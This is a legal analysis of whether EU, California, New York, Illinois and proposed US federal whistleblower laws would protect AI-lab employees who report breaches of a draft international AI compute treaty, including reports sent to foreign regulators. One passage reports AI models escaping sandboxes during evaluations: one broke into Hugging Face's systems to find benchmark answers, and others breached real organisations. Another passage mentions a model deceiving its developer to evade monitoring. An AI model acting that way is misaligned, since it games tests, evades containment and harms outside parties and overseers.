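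It is less clear that contacting one foreign body counts as a public disclosure. The directive defines the term as making information "available in the public domain". On a narrow reading, a confidential letter to an inspectorate doesn't fit that definition, since the sender wants to keep the information from everyone else. The directive also has separate rules for confidential reports to outside bodies, which specify who may receive them. Those limits would lose much of their purpose if a report to any foreign agency counted as a public disclosure.

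The wider reading relies on recital 45 of the European Union's directive, which gives examples of how a person might put information in the public domain. These include telling the media, elected officials, civil society organisations, trade unions or professional bodies. People often speak to a member of parliament or a charity in private. If such a conversation counts, the information does not have to reach everybody, and "public domain" may mean little more than outside the employer and the official channels. The recital introduces its examples with "for instance", so others are possible, and it does not require an elected official to be European.

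Another argument appeals to proportionality. A letter to an inspectorate with strict secrecy rules would usually harm a company less than a newspaper article with the same contents, so it seems odd to protect only the article. An employer could reply that publication at least lets everyone check the allegation and the company defend itself. A private disclosure to a rival government might give that government a commercial or military advantage without benefiting the public.

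Courts seem more likely to adopt the narrow reading when the report goes to a government department or a treaty body. They can use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but not to contradict those articles. Recital 45 also lists the kinds of people and groups who might bring a matter into public debate. An American senator who could raise the allegation at an open hearing fits that description much better than an inspector who has promised to keep it secret. A whistleblower who reported to a treaty body that kept reports confidential would therefore have a weaker claim to have made a public disclosure.

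An engineer who meets the conditions of Article 15 has a much firmer legal basis for full publication, but publication is a poor way to run verification. The company would learn of the allegation when the inspectors did and could start moving chips or deleting records. Publication could also spread technical details that help other developers do the same dangerous work. The engineer has immunity only if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, so she would have to be careful about how much she published.

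### Secret, military and unreleased AI

Protection depends on more than who receives the report. The directive does not change the rules on classified information, so if a government classified a training project, it could prosecute an engineer for revealing classified details even if she sent them only to the AI Office.

The directive also leaves national security to each member state, but this does not exclude every report connected to defence. The directive specifically excludes reports about breaches of defence and security procurement rules, unless the relevant EU law covers them. The effect of the general national security wording on other reports is less certain, but a government that wanted to keep a report about a sensitive AI project from Brussels would certainly rely on it.

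Article 87 covers only infringements of the AI Act, and the Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A treaty that limited all large training runs would apply to secret military models too, but an engineer who revealed one would not be reporting an infringement of the Act.

The Act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, and it excludes models made solely for scientific research. European law mostly regulates products, whereas the draft treaty would regulate training itself. A developer could train a model far above the treaty's limit, keep it for internal research and perhaps never infringe the AI Act. The boundary is less clear for a model that the developer intends to release, because some of the Act's duties require work before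 release.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show that AI models can breach outside systems before a product reaches the market. In July, an OpenAI model taking a benchmark test escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because supposedly isolated test environments had live internet access.

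Help Net Security says these are the incidents the EU is trying to pre-empt. However, if a model in such an incident had not been released, its developer could argue that the AI Act did not apply. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is not clearly a test of that kind. An engineer who reported the incident to the AI Office would probably be protected either way, since she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information was within the directive's scope. Legal uncertainty makes that belief easier to justify, and her case would be weaker once a court had ruled that the Act did not cover such incidents.

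### When breaking a treaty would break Union law

A treaty that the EU has concluded binds its institutions and member states. This makes the treaty part of Union law in a broad sense, but the directive would not necessarily protect a worker who reported a breach of it. The directive covers breaches that relate to the laws and subjects it lists, and Article 87 adds only infringements of the AI Act. To protect reports of treaty breaches, legislators would have to connect the treaty to one of those laws or subjects.

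They have done this for other treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The EU put those restrictions into a regulation, and the annex to the Whistleblower Directive includes the EU's rules on these chemicals. A factory worker who reports illegal production to a national authority is therefore reporting a breach of Union law, and the directive protects her. If she wrote to the Protocol's secretariat instead, she would have the same problem as the engineer who wrote to an AI inspectorate.

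The Whistleblower Directive's annex covers nuclear safety, radiation and radioactive waste, but it does not list the rules on nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to make weapons. A worker who discovered a diversion could rely on the annex's nuclear entries only if the same conduct also broke a safety or waste rule, even though EU countries have accepted international inspections for decades. An AI treaty that limited training would resemble safeguards more than safety rules, so legislators should not assume that the directive would cover breaches of it.

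The simplest solution would be to write the treaty's limits into the AI Act. Article 87 would then cover breaches of those limits without being reworded. But legislators would also have to narrow the Act's exclusions, because the Act does not apply until a model goes on sale, so a limit on training would have little effect. Alternatively, they could pass a separate law on the treaty and add it to the directive's annex.

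According to the recitals, the annex's references to the listed laws automatically include later amendments and the measures that EU or national authorities adopt under those laws. This is useful for a treaty whose limits may change quickly. If the treaty lowered its compute threshold and the Commission had the power to copy the new figure into EU rules, a worker could report a breach of the new threshold without an amendment to the directive.

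The directive's definition of a breach would also help, because it includes conduct that is formally lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. For example, a developer might split one large training run into several smaller ones, each just under the limit, and then combine the results. An engineer who reported this could reasonably argue that it was a breach even if no individual run was illegal.

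### Passing a report to another country

A worker who does not want to risk contacting a foreign body could report to the AI Office and hope that it passes on the information. Article 78 of the AI Act may allow this. It requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. However, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries when necessary, if they have agreements with those countries that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

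An American or Japanese regulator could receive information under Article 78, but a treaty body is not a national regulator. The EU would probably need a separate legal basis, in the treaty or the law implementing it, to send the body confidential material. Article 78 also lets the authorities decide whether to share information. A whistleblower has no right to demand that they do, and she might never know whether the inspectors had seen her evidence.

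A whistleblower's identity has stronger protection than the rest of her report. Under the Whistleblower Directive, authorities may reveal it without her consent only when the law requires them to, in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings. Article 78 of the AI Act does not seem to meet this exception because it permits sharing information but does not require it. An inspection by a treaty body would not clearly count as an investigation by national authorities either.

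The same rule protects any other information from which someone could work out who she is. This is a serious restriction when a report concerns a small project, because a description of a six-person meeting, or a file that only four engineers could open, may identify her as surely as her name. If an authority removed all such details before sending the report abroad, the remaining allegation might be too vague to justify an inspection.

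These confidentiality rules bind member states, and the AI Office follows the same standards voluntarily. A future Commission could change that policy more easily than it could change a directive. EU data protection law would still limit what personal data the office could send abroad, but a whistleblower might reasonably want the full protection written into legislation before trusting the office with evidence against a powerful government.

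The test for trade secrets is looser. They can be disclosed as far as proper follow-up requires, and follow-up includes checking whether an allegation is accurate. If only a foreign regulator could check whether a company had trained the model it declared, sending that regulator the relevant technical details might be proper follow-up, but sending the company's whole training code just because the regulator was interested in it would not be.

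The best way to satisfy the identity rule is to ask the whistleblower for her consent. She may be willing to let inspectors know who she is, or she may agree to share identifying details with a treaty body provided her own government does not receive them. The AI Office could ask her through the tool's secure inbox even if it did not know her name.

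## California's SB 53 and the frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois

An engineer in San Francisco who sends evidence to the European Union's AI Office has no European protection from retaliation, and she probably has none under California law either. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might turn to that office anyway if they cannot find an expert office in the United States. They cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch's organisation, AIWI, ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents.

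California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress suspends them first. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The best argument for protecting a report to a foreign agency comes from an older California statute rather than from any of these laws. That statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every industry and does not specify which governments' agencies it means.

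### The recipients in section 1107.1

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. The codified text on FindLaw forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for giving information to any of these recipients:

- the Attorney General;
- "a federal authority";
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

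The developer also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure. It therefore cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop a covered employee from writing to the Attorney General about a reportable matter, but section 1107.1 does not bar it from enforcing the same agreement against an employee who writes to a foreign inspectorate.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or that of the United States, though either would be an American official. LawAI and Ganz and Koch take it to mean California's, and the rest of SB 53 supports that reading. The full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, allows the Attorney General to pass employees' reports to "the federal government", which would be an odd power to give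 a federal official. The Attorney General must also send an anonymised summary of the reports to California's Governor and Legislature every year from January 2027.

SB 53 does not define "federal authority." LawAI thinks the phrase is broad on its face but may leave out members of Congress, and Luskin has the same doubt. California's legislators could have copied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which expressly names members of Congress. An employee who wanted to brief a senator about a catastrophic risk would be safer writing to a federal agency instead.

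A judge would have little reason to read "federal authority" in SB 53 as including a foreign ministry, although the phrase alone could describe some foreign offices, such as Germany's federal ministries and federal police. Elsewhere in SB 53, legislators used "federal" to mean the United States, as in "any federal or state law" and lawful activity of "the federal government". In April 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a version that had "federal authorities" in the plural, again next to the Attorney General, and nothing in its discussion hints at recipients abroad. A treaty secretariat is also not a federal body in any ordinary sense.

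A treaty would partly fit the list of protected recipients if member states carried out the inspections themselves, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because an American inspection agency would be a federal authority. An employee would be protected when reporting to that agency, and perhaps to an American official on a mixed inspection team, but not to a Chinese official on the same team. If the American government had ordered the breach, the employee's protected external routes would be the federal government itself and a state official with no power to inspect for the treaty.

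The categories of internal recipient do not cover inspectors either. An inspector with treaty powers to question staff has some authority over them, but "a person with authority over the covered employee" most naturally means her manager. The fourth recipient must also be a covered employee, so a report to a company lawyer with no responsibility for safety incidents might not count under section 1107.1, even if the lawyer could have fixed the problem.

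The list even omits California's Office of Emergency Services, to which developers must report critical safety incidents, an omission LawAI calls unusual. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a legal violation to that office, but not one who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Since legislators left out this state office, courts are unlikely to add a foreign one by interpretation.

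### Who is a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) if this causes death, injury or loss of property. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside tests meant to provoke it.

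LawAI describes a broad and a narrow reading of who is covered. The broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, because that work helps prevent the theft of model weights. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or only those members of it who deal with catastrophic risks. Before reporting a danger, an engineer would have to guess which reading a court would choose.

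Legislators narrowed the group of covered employees as the bill progressed. The April 2025 version protected all employees of a developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators had removed contractors by September, and Ganz and Koch report that legislators dropped protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. The builders, security guards and chip suppliers who might know about a hidden data centre are not covered employees on any reading.

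The employer must also be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two companies publicly known to be above that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, so a company whose largest training run used 10²⁵ operations would exceed it tenfold, but its staff would have no claim under section 1107.1, no matter what they reported or to whom.

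Once a company has crossed the threshold, SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover reports about its smaller models. The law's disclosure duties concern "frontier models", but its whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A covered employee at OpenAI could therefore report a danger from a model trained with well under 10²⁶ operations.

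### The danger a report must concern

The first reportable matter is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

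- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that the second item excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large, and that a model that endangered hundreds of people through separate incidents might not qualify. New risks are also hard to quantify, so an employee may know that a safeguard has failed but be unable to estimate whether 30 people or 300 could die. Needing only reasonable cause for her belief reduces this problem, but Luskin expects companies to litigate every qualification in the definition.

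Most breaches of a compute limit would fail this test. Suppose a frontier developer secretly trained a model like DeepSeek's V3, using about three times the compute the draft treaty allows. Anyone can already download V3, so an engineer would struggle to show that another such model posed a specific danger of mass death. But the company would have broken the treaty, and inspectors would want to know. A compute limit is meant to stop developers well before a model becomes dangerous, so the most useful report would often come too early to show the danger that section 1107.1 requires.

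The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin objects that lawful activity can still kill people, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The exclusion would matter a great deal under a treaty, because a secret US project that broke the treaty might still be lawful federal activity if no domestic law prohibited it. A private developer doing the work under contract could argue that the exclusion covered it too. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer, so a secrecy clause in that contract might defeat an employee's claim.

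### Violations of the Act

A covered employee can instead report a violation of SB 53 itself, without having to show any danger. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, disclose critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

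These are duties to publish, report and keep promises. SB 53 does not cap training compute or require developers to register data centres. Exceeding a treaty's compute limit would not itself violate SB 53, and a company that never released the resulting model would not have to publish a transparency report about it.

Some treaty breaches would violate SB 53 indirectly. A large developer must explain how it incorporates "international standards" into its framework. If the developer promised there to stay within a treaty's limits, a secret training run that exceeded them would break the promise, and a covered employee could report the violation. But the promise is voluntary, and the developer could withdraw it if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

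SB 53's ban on false statements may also cover what a developer tells treaty inspectors, because it applies to statements about catastrophic risk or its management even outside the documents that SB 53 requires. A developer that gave inspectors faked safety results could well violate the ban. A false figure for the number of operations in a training run is less clearly a statement about catastrophic risk. In either case, an employee would be protected if she reported the lie to the Attorney General, but section 1107.1 would not protect her if she reported it to the inspectors.

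### Whether section 1102.5 reaches a foreign agency

Section 1102.5 protects employees in all industries, whether or not they work on safety. SB 53 expressly leaves the section intact, so a salesperson at an AI company who learns that the company's published safety claims are false can rely on it. The current text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) covers information given to "a government or law enforcement agency", to the employee's superiors, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. The longer extract in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) shows that the section also covers employees who give information to, or testify before, "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry".

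The statute does not require the agency to be American. That omission seems significant because legislators did specify which laws an employee could report on. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. A worker who had written to a foreign regulator could argue that legislators chose not to limit the agencies to domestic ones, as they had the laws.

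California courts have tended to read section 1102.5 broadly. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian* (2015), a dental practice fired an employee who had told the police that someone had stolen her ring at work. The employer argued on appeal that the statute covered only wrongdoing by the business. The court found no such limit in the statute's plain words, and she kept her award of $117,768, according to JD Supra. The same method helps an employee argue that "government agency" includes foreign agencies, because the statute does not put "state or federal" before the phrase.

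The second case concerned a bar worker who had complained to her employer about unpaid wages. According to Perkins Coie, the lower courts rejected the claim under section 1102.5, the appeal court because it took "disclose" to mean telling someone something they do not already know. The California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) and held that a report is protected even if the recipient already knows of the violation. This would matter in an inspection, where an engineer may only confirm what inspectors suspect.

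Neither case involved a foreign agency, and there are good arguments on the employer's side. The laws an employee can report on are all American, so a foreign regulator normally cannot enforce them. The broad reading would also protect a letter to any government, including one under American sanctions, and California's legislators would very likely have said so if they had intended that.

The employer could also cite *Small v. United States* (2005). Gary Small had served a prison sentence in Japan for smuggling guns, and was later prosecuted in the United States under a federal law that bars people convicted "in any court" from having a firearm. The US Supreme Court held, 5–3, that "any court" meant any American court, because legislators ordinarily have domestic matters in mind. The decision does not bind California courts interpreting a California statute, but its reasoning applies easily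 to "a government agency", which is if anything less sweeping than "any court".

A court would therefore probably read "government or law enforcement agency" to mean only American agencies, although the question is more open than under section 1107.1. A treaty secretariat would face a further obstacle because it is not an agency of any one government.

Its inspectors would fit more easily within the phrase "any public body conducting an investigation". An international inspectorate is public in the sense that states create and fund it, and an inspection is a kind of investigation. An engineer who answered its questions during an official visit would have a stronger argument for protection than one who wrote to it unprompted, especially if the United States had agreed to the visit. But she would still need reasonable cause to believe that her answer disclosed a violation. An engineer who supplied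 a key fact without suspecting a violation would not meet that condition.

The reported violation must also be of American law. A ratified treaty can be part of federal law under the US Constitution, but it is not literally a federal statute or regulation. If Congress passed an act making the treaty's limits binding on developers, a breach would violate a federal statute, and any employee could report it to an American agency under section 1102.5. Without such an act, the employee would have to find some other law that her employer had broken.

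The engineer who writes to the European AI Office has a similar difficulty. An infringement of the EU's AI Act is a violation of foreign law, so it is not enough by itself. The same conduct may also violate SB 53, for example if the company made the same false claim about catastrophic risk in Brussels and in California. She would then satisfy the condition about the violation, and her case would depend on whether the AI Office is a "government agency".

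California gives strong procedural help to employees whose reports qualify. Under section 1107.1, a covered employee who shows that her protected report contributed to her dismissal wins unless the developer proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If she also sent a letter abroad, that letter could be such a reason, as it could under the European directive. She can ask a court to order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The official penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

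### Where California may send a report

A covered employee who reports to California's Attorney General cannot count on the state to inform anyone abroad. SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", according to the codified text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The list includes no foreign government or international body. The law does not expressly prohibit sending reports elsewhere, but a list this specific implies that the state would need separate authority to do so, and the US Constitution limits what a state can do in foreign affairs.

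California could send the report to Washington, and a federal agency could forward it under federal rules. But state officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they send anything. The transmission rule does not require them to ask for the whistleblower's consent or to remove her name, although European authorities generally must.

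California's external channels have some confidentiality protection, so LawAI's criticism that they have no confidentiality requirements is slightly too harsh. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review of a call. The rule does not clearly protect the caller after that, when officials would be most likely to pass the report on. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so a foreign embassy could not obtain one with a records request.

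SB 53 requires a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident within 24 hours. If a model were about to cause deaths in Canada, a Canadian agency might be an appropriate authority. The company could then be free to warn that agency directly, but section 1107.1 would not protect an employee who gave the same warning herself.

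### New York

New York's Governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Law firms disagree about whether the act protects whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections among the features of all three states' laws. Davis Polk lists the lack of these protections in New York's law as one of its main differences from California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds none in the RAISE Act. Davis Polk and Davis Wright Tremaine are more convincing because they compare the laws on this point, while Crowell & Moring mentions it in a general list. The Future of Privacy Forum's detailed comparison of whistleblower provisions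 likewise names only California and Illinois.

Employees of AI companies in New York therefore depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers private employers generally. It is more generous than California's law in some respects. LawAI notes that it protects contractors as well as employees, and that both can report a significant danger to even one person. An individual contractor hired by an AI company to test a model could therefore report that the model is dangerous without estimating how many people it might kill.

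Section 740 is stricter about recipients. Outside the workplace, it protects disclosures to a "public body", defined by a list of legislatures, courts, regulators, law enforcement agencies and executive departments. The list names Congress and otherwise describes these bodies as federal, state or local. This settles the question about Congress that California left open, but it also rules out the argument that "government agency" might mean any government's agency. Neither a foreign regulator nor a treaty body is federal, state or local as an American statute uses those words. The same definition applies when a worker gives information to a public body conducting an investigation, so an engineer in New York who answered international inspectors would have a weaker case than one in California.

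Under Section 740, a worker is also generally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the public faces imminent and serious danger, or she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy evidence. A hidden training run would often fit the evidence exception, but she would have to defend that judgement later.

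### Illinois

The Governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Unlike New York's law, it has its own whistleblower provisions. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes two reportable matters that closely follow California's: a substantial risk to public safety arising from catastrophic AI risk, and a violation of the Act. Someone reporting a breach of a treaty's compute limit would therefore face much the same obstacles in Illinois as in California.

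Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, update employees monthly on their reports and inform officers and directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine presents this as an improvement on California's law, but California's section 1107.1 already requires all of it. Covered employees in Illinois can also use the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline, another domestic route.

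McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains that SB 315 also amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act, the state's general whistleblower statute, to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations. This may matter for enforcement because SB 315 itself gives individuals no right to sue, whereas the Whistleblower Act lets employees sue their employers.

The Whistleblower Act's general rule protects disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency", the same words as in California's section 1102.5. An engineer in Chicago who wrote to a foreign regulator could make the same textual argument as one in San Francisco, and her employer could make the same counterarguments. Good faith is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause, which would help her if she was wrong about the facts, but not if she was wrong about whether a foreign regulator counts as a government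 agency.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits of large developers, starting in January 2028. The auditors will see some of the information treaty inspectors would want, and the law requires publication of the audit reports, so foreign governments can read them. An auditor who found something alarming that the published report left out would have less protection than the developer's safety staff if she disclosed it, because she works for the audit firm and the Act's protections are for covered employees.

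## The federal bills before the US Congress

The Illinois auditor would be safer under the AIWPA, the strongest of the federal whistleblower bills on AI. The bill would bind any employer in commerce that pays someone to work, so an audit firm, a chip manufacturer or a data centre's security contractor could not punish its own workers for protected disclosures. Gitau and colleagues were right that a developer could still shut out an outside evaluator, but her employer could not lawfully fire her for reporting.

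The AIWPA does not name foreign governments, but it omits a word that an older statute contains, which leaves some room to argue that it protects reports to foreign agencies. A court would probably reject that argument. Congress also has very little time left to pass the bill.

### Whether "a regulatory agency" can be foreign

Section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would let a worker take information to the Attorney General or "the appropriate regulatory official", to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", or to any member or committee of Congress. The list closely follows the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, except that Sarbanes-Oxley requires the agency to be "Federal". The bill omits that word, presumably for a reason.

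A worker who had written to the European Union's AI Office would rely on the ordinary meaning of the bill's words. The AI Office is a regulator, and it enforces rules that American developers must follow when they sell models in Europe. The worker could also point out that the bill's drafters wrote "Federal law" when they defined an AI violation, so they evidently knew to write "Federal" when they meant it.

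Her employer could argue that the list omits "Federal" simply so that it also covers state agencies, such as the office of California's attorney general, who already receives reports under SB 53. Outside section 3, the word "agency" appears only in the phrase "agency business process", which looks borrowed from rules for US government departments. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also describes the disclosures at stake as "to the federal government, including Congress". Judges give a senator's press releases little weight, but this one fits the employer's reading.

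The employer's main authority would again be *Small v. United States*, the gun case about the words "any court". Justice Breyer's majority opinion gave practical reasons for presuming that Congress meant only American courts. Some countries punish conduct that is legal in the United States, and some do not give defendants a fair trial. Counting foreign convictions would also have produced inconsistent results, because the gun law exempted antitrust offences only under federal or state law. Someone convicted of fixing prices abroad would have been barred from having a gun, even though the same conviction in Ohio would not have barred them.

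In dissent, Justice Thomas made much the same argument as the worker would. Congress had written "Federal" and "State" elsewhere in the gun law when it wanted a domestic limit, so he thought it intended no such limit where it left those words out.

The majority's practical reasons apply quite well to the AIWPA, because foreign agencies differ as much as foreign courts do. China's Ministry of Public Security is a law enforcement agency in the ordinary sense of the term, but few members of Congress would knowingly vote to protect reports to it.

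The worker could answer with *Pasquantino v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Small*. The court upheld, 5–4, the American wire fraud convictions of men who had smuggled liquor into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes. The majority observed that the fraud statute expressly covered foreign commerce, so Congress had not been thinking only of domestic matters. The worker could make the same argument about the AIWPA, because it mentions a "foreign entity". But the bill uses that phrase for someone who might steal AI technology, which hardly suggests that its drafters wanted reports to go abroad.

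The employer seems more likely to win, mainly because the wish to include state agencies easily explains the missing word. The AI Office would be the worker's best test case because it regulates American developers. But a court that accepted her argument would struggle to explain why the same words excluded the Chinese police.

### Why a treaty secretariat fits worse

An agency is normally part of one government, while a treaty secretariat serves several. Some international bodies are called agencies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Congress tends to use a separate term for international bodies. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe officials abroad, originally covered officials of foreign governments and their agencies. In 1998 Congress added officials of "a public international organization", which would have been unnecessary if "agency"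 already included such organizations.

A secretariat may not be "regulatory" either. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could adjust the compute thresholds, which is close to regulation, but it would have no direct authority over a developer.

### Answering an inspector's questions

Section 3 separately protects a worker who testifies or assists in an investigation by "an appropriate regulatory or law enforcement agency", the Department of Justice or Congress. The item on reports does not include the word "appropriate". An employer would argue that a foreign agency with no legal power in the United States cannot be appropriate. If the United States had ratified a treaty that let foreign inspectors question staff, the inspectors would have such a power, but they would still have to count as an agency.

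The AIWPA would better protect employees who answer investigators' questions without suspecting a violation. California's section 1102.5 requires the employee to believe that she is disclosing a violation. The federal bill requires the investigation to relate to information about a violation or a security lapse, but does not expressly require the person answering questions to suspect anything. For example, if a colleague had already told a US agency about a secret training run, an engineer who then gave the agency's investigators the chip-use figures for the same week, without knowing why they mattered, would seem to qualify.

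An employer could reply that "the information" must be information that she herself had reported. On either reading, the clause would be hard to apply to a routine inspection where no violation is suspected.

Joint interviews would be the safest arrangement for staff. If an American official asked the questions as part of a US agency's own investigation, an engineer who answered would be assisting that agency, even with a Chinese inspector in the room.

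### A lawful act

The bill protects only a "lawful act". It does not change the laws on secrecy, trade secrets or exports, several of which could apply to a report sent abroad.

The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass on stolen trade secrets knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected crime, but only if they disclose them to a lawyer or to federal, state or local officials. Export rules also restrict some technical data about advanced chips.

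The Logan Act of 1799 is another obstacle. It forbids Americans to correspond with a foreign government, without authority, in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have never won a conviction under it, and they last tried in the nineteenth century. But a letter telling the Chinese government that the United States is violating a treaty comes fairly close to what the Act forbids. An employer could raise the Act in a civil case even if prosecutors had brought no charges.

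A worker could avoid much of this risk by leaving code and chip designs out of her report. She could still state, for example, that a company carried out an undeclared training run at a certain building in March. However, the draft treaty asks for "credible information", and each file she attached to support her account would also make it easier for her employer to call the disclosure unlawful.

### When a breach of the treaty is an "AI violation"

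Under the first of the AIWPA's two definitions, an "AI violation" is a violation of federal law, including rules and regulations, connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. Whether a treaty breach would count depends largely on *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for his part in the murder of two teenage girls. The police had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court held, 6–3, that Texas did not have to comply. The United States had a duty under international law to obey the ruling, but neither the ruling nor the memorandum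 was law that American courts had to enforce.

According to the majority, a treaty becomes enforceable law within the United States if Congress passes an act to implement it or if the treaty is self-executing, meaning that it is written to take effect without legislation and the Senate approves it on those terms. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this phrase as a promise that governments would act later, so it did not bind judges directly.

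The draft AI treaty contains promises of the same kind, because it obliges states to ban large training runs. Until Congress enacted such a ban, an American company would not violate federal law merely by exceeding the treaty's limit. A worker who told the FBI about the run might therefore have no protection under the first definition, even though the FBI is plainly on the bill's list of recipients.

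An implementing act could also leave a gap if the head of the draft treaty's technical body later made an emergency change to the compute thresholds. Such a change resembles the international court's ruling in Medellín's case, so it would not bind American developers unless Congress had made such changes binding in advance.

If the treaty were self-executing, the AIWPA would be more useful than California's section 1102.5, because the AIWPA's term "federal law" naturally includes a ratified treaty of that kind and section 1102.5's term "federal statute" does not.

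False declarations fit within the bill more easily than hidden training runs. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the US government is already a federal crime. If developers filed their declarations with an American agency, which then sent them to the treaty body, a developer that understated a training run would break existing law. A worker could report the lie to that agency under the AIWPA even if Congress had never implemented the treaty. She might not be able to report a secret data centre on the same basis if no law had required the company to declare it.

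### Dangers that break no law

The bill's second definition covers a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the bill's defining feature. They point out that federal whistleblower law has used the standard for decades, and that courts have not required workers to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. A danger to a few people could qualify under the AIWPA but not under SB 53. The AIWPA also lacks SB 53's exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government.

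Exceeding a compute limit may still not be a specific enough danger by itself. The reference to national security helps somewhat, because a worker could reasonably believe that secretly breaking a treaty with China would lead China to abandon its own limits. But a government that had ordered the breach would argue that the new model made the country safer, and judges are usually reluctant to overrule the executive on such questions.

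Timing is also a problem. The violation is the employer's failure to respond, so a worker who called a regulator the day she discovered a problem might have to explain what her employer had failed to do. She would have a stronger case if she had first told a manager and nothing had happened, but an hour's warning might give the company enough time to delete the evidence.

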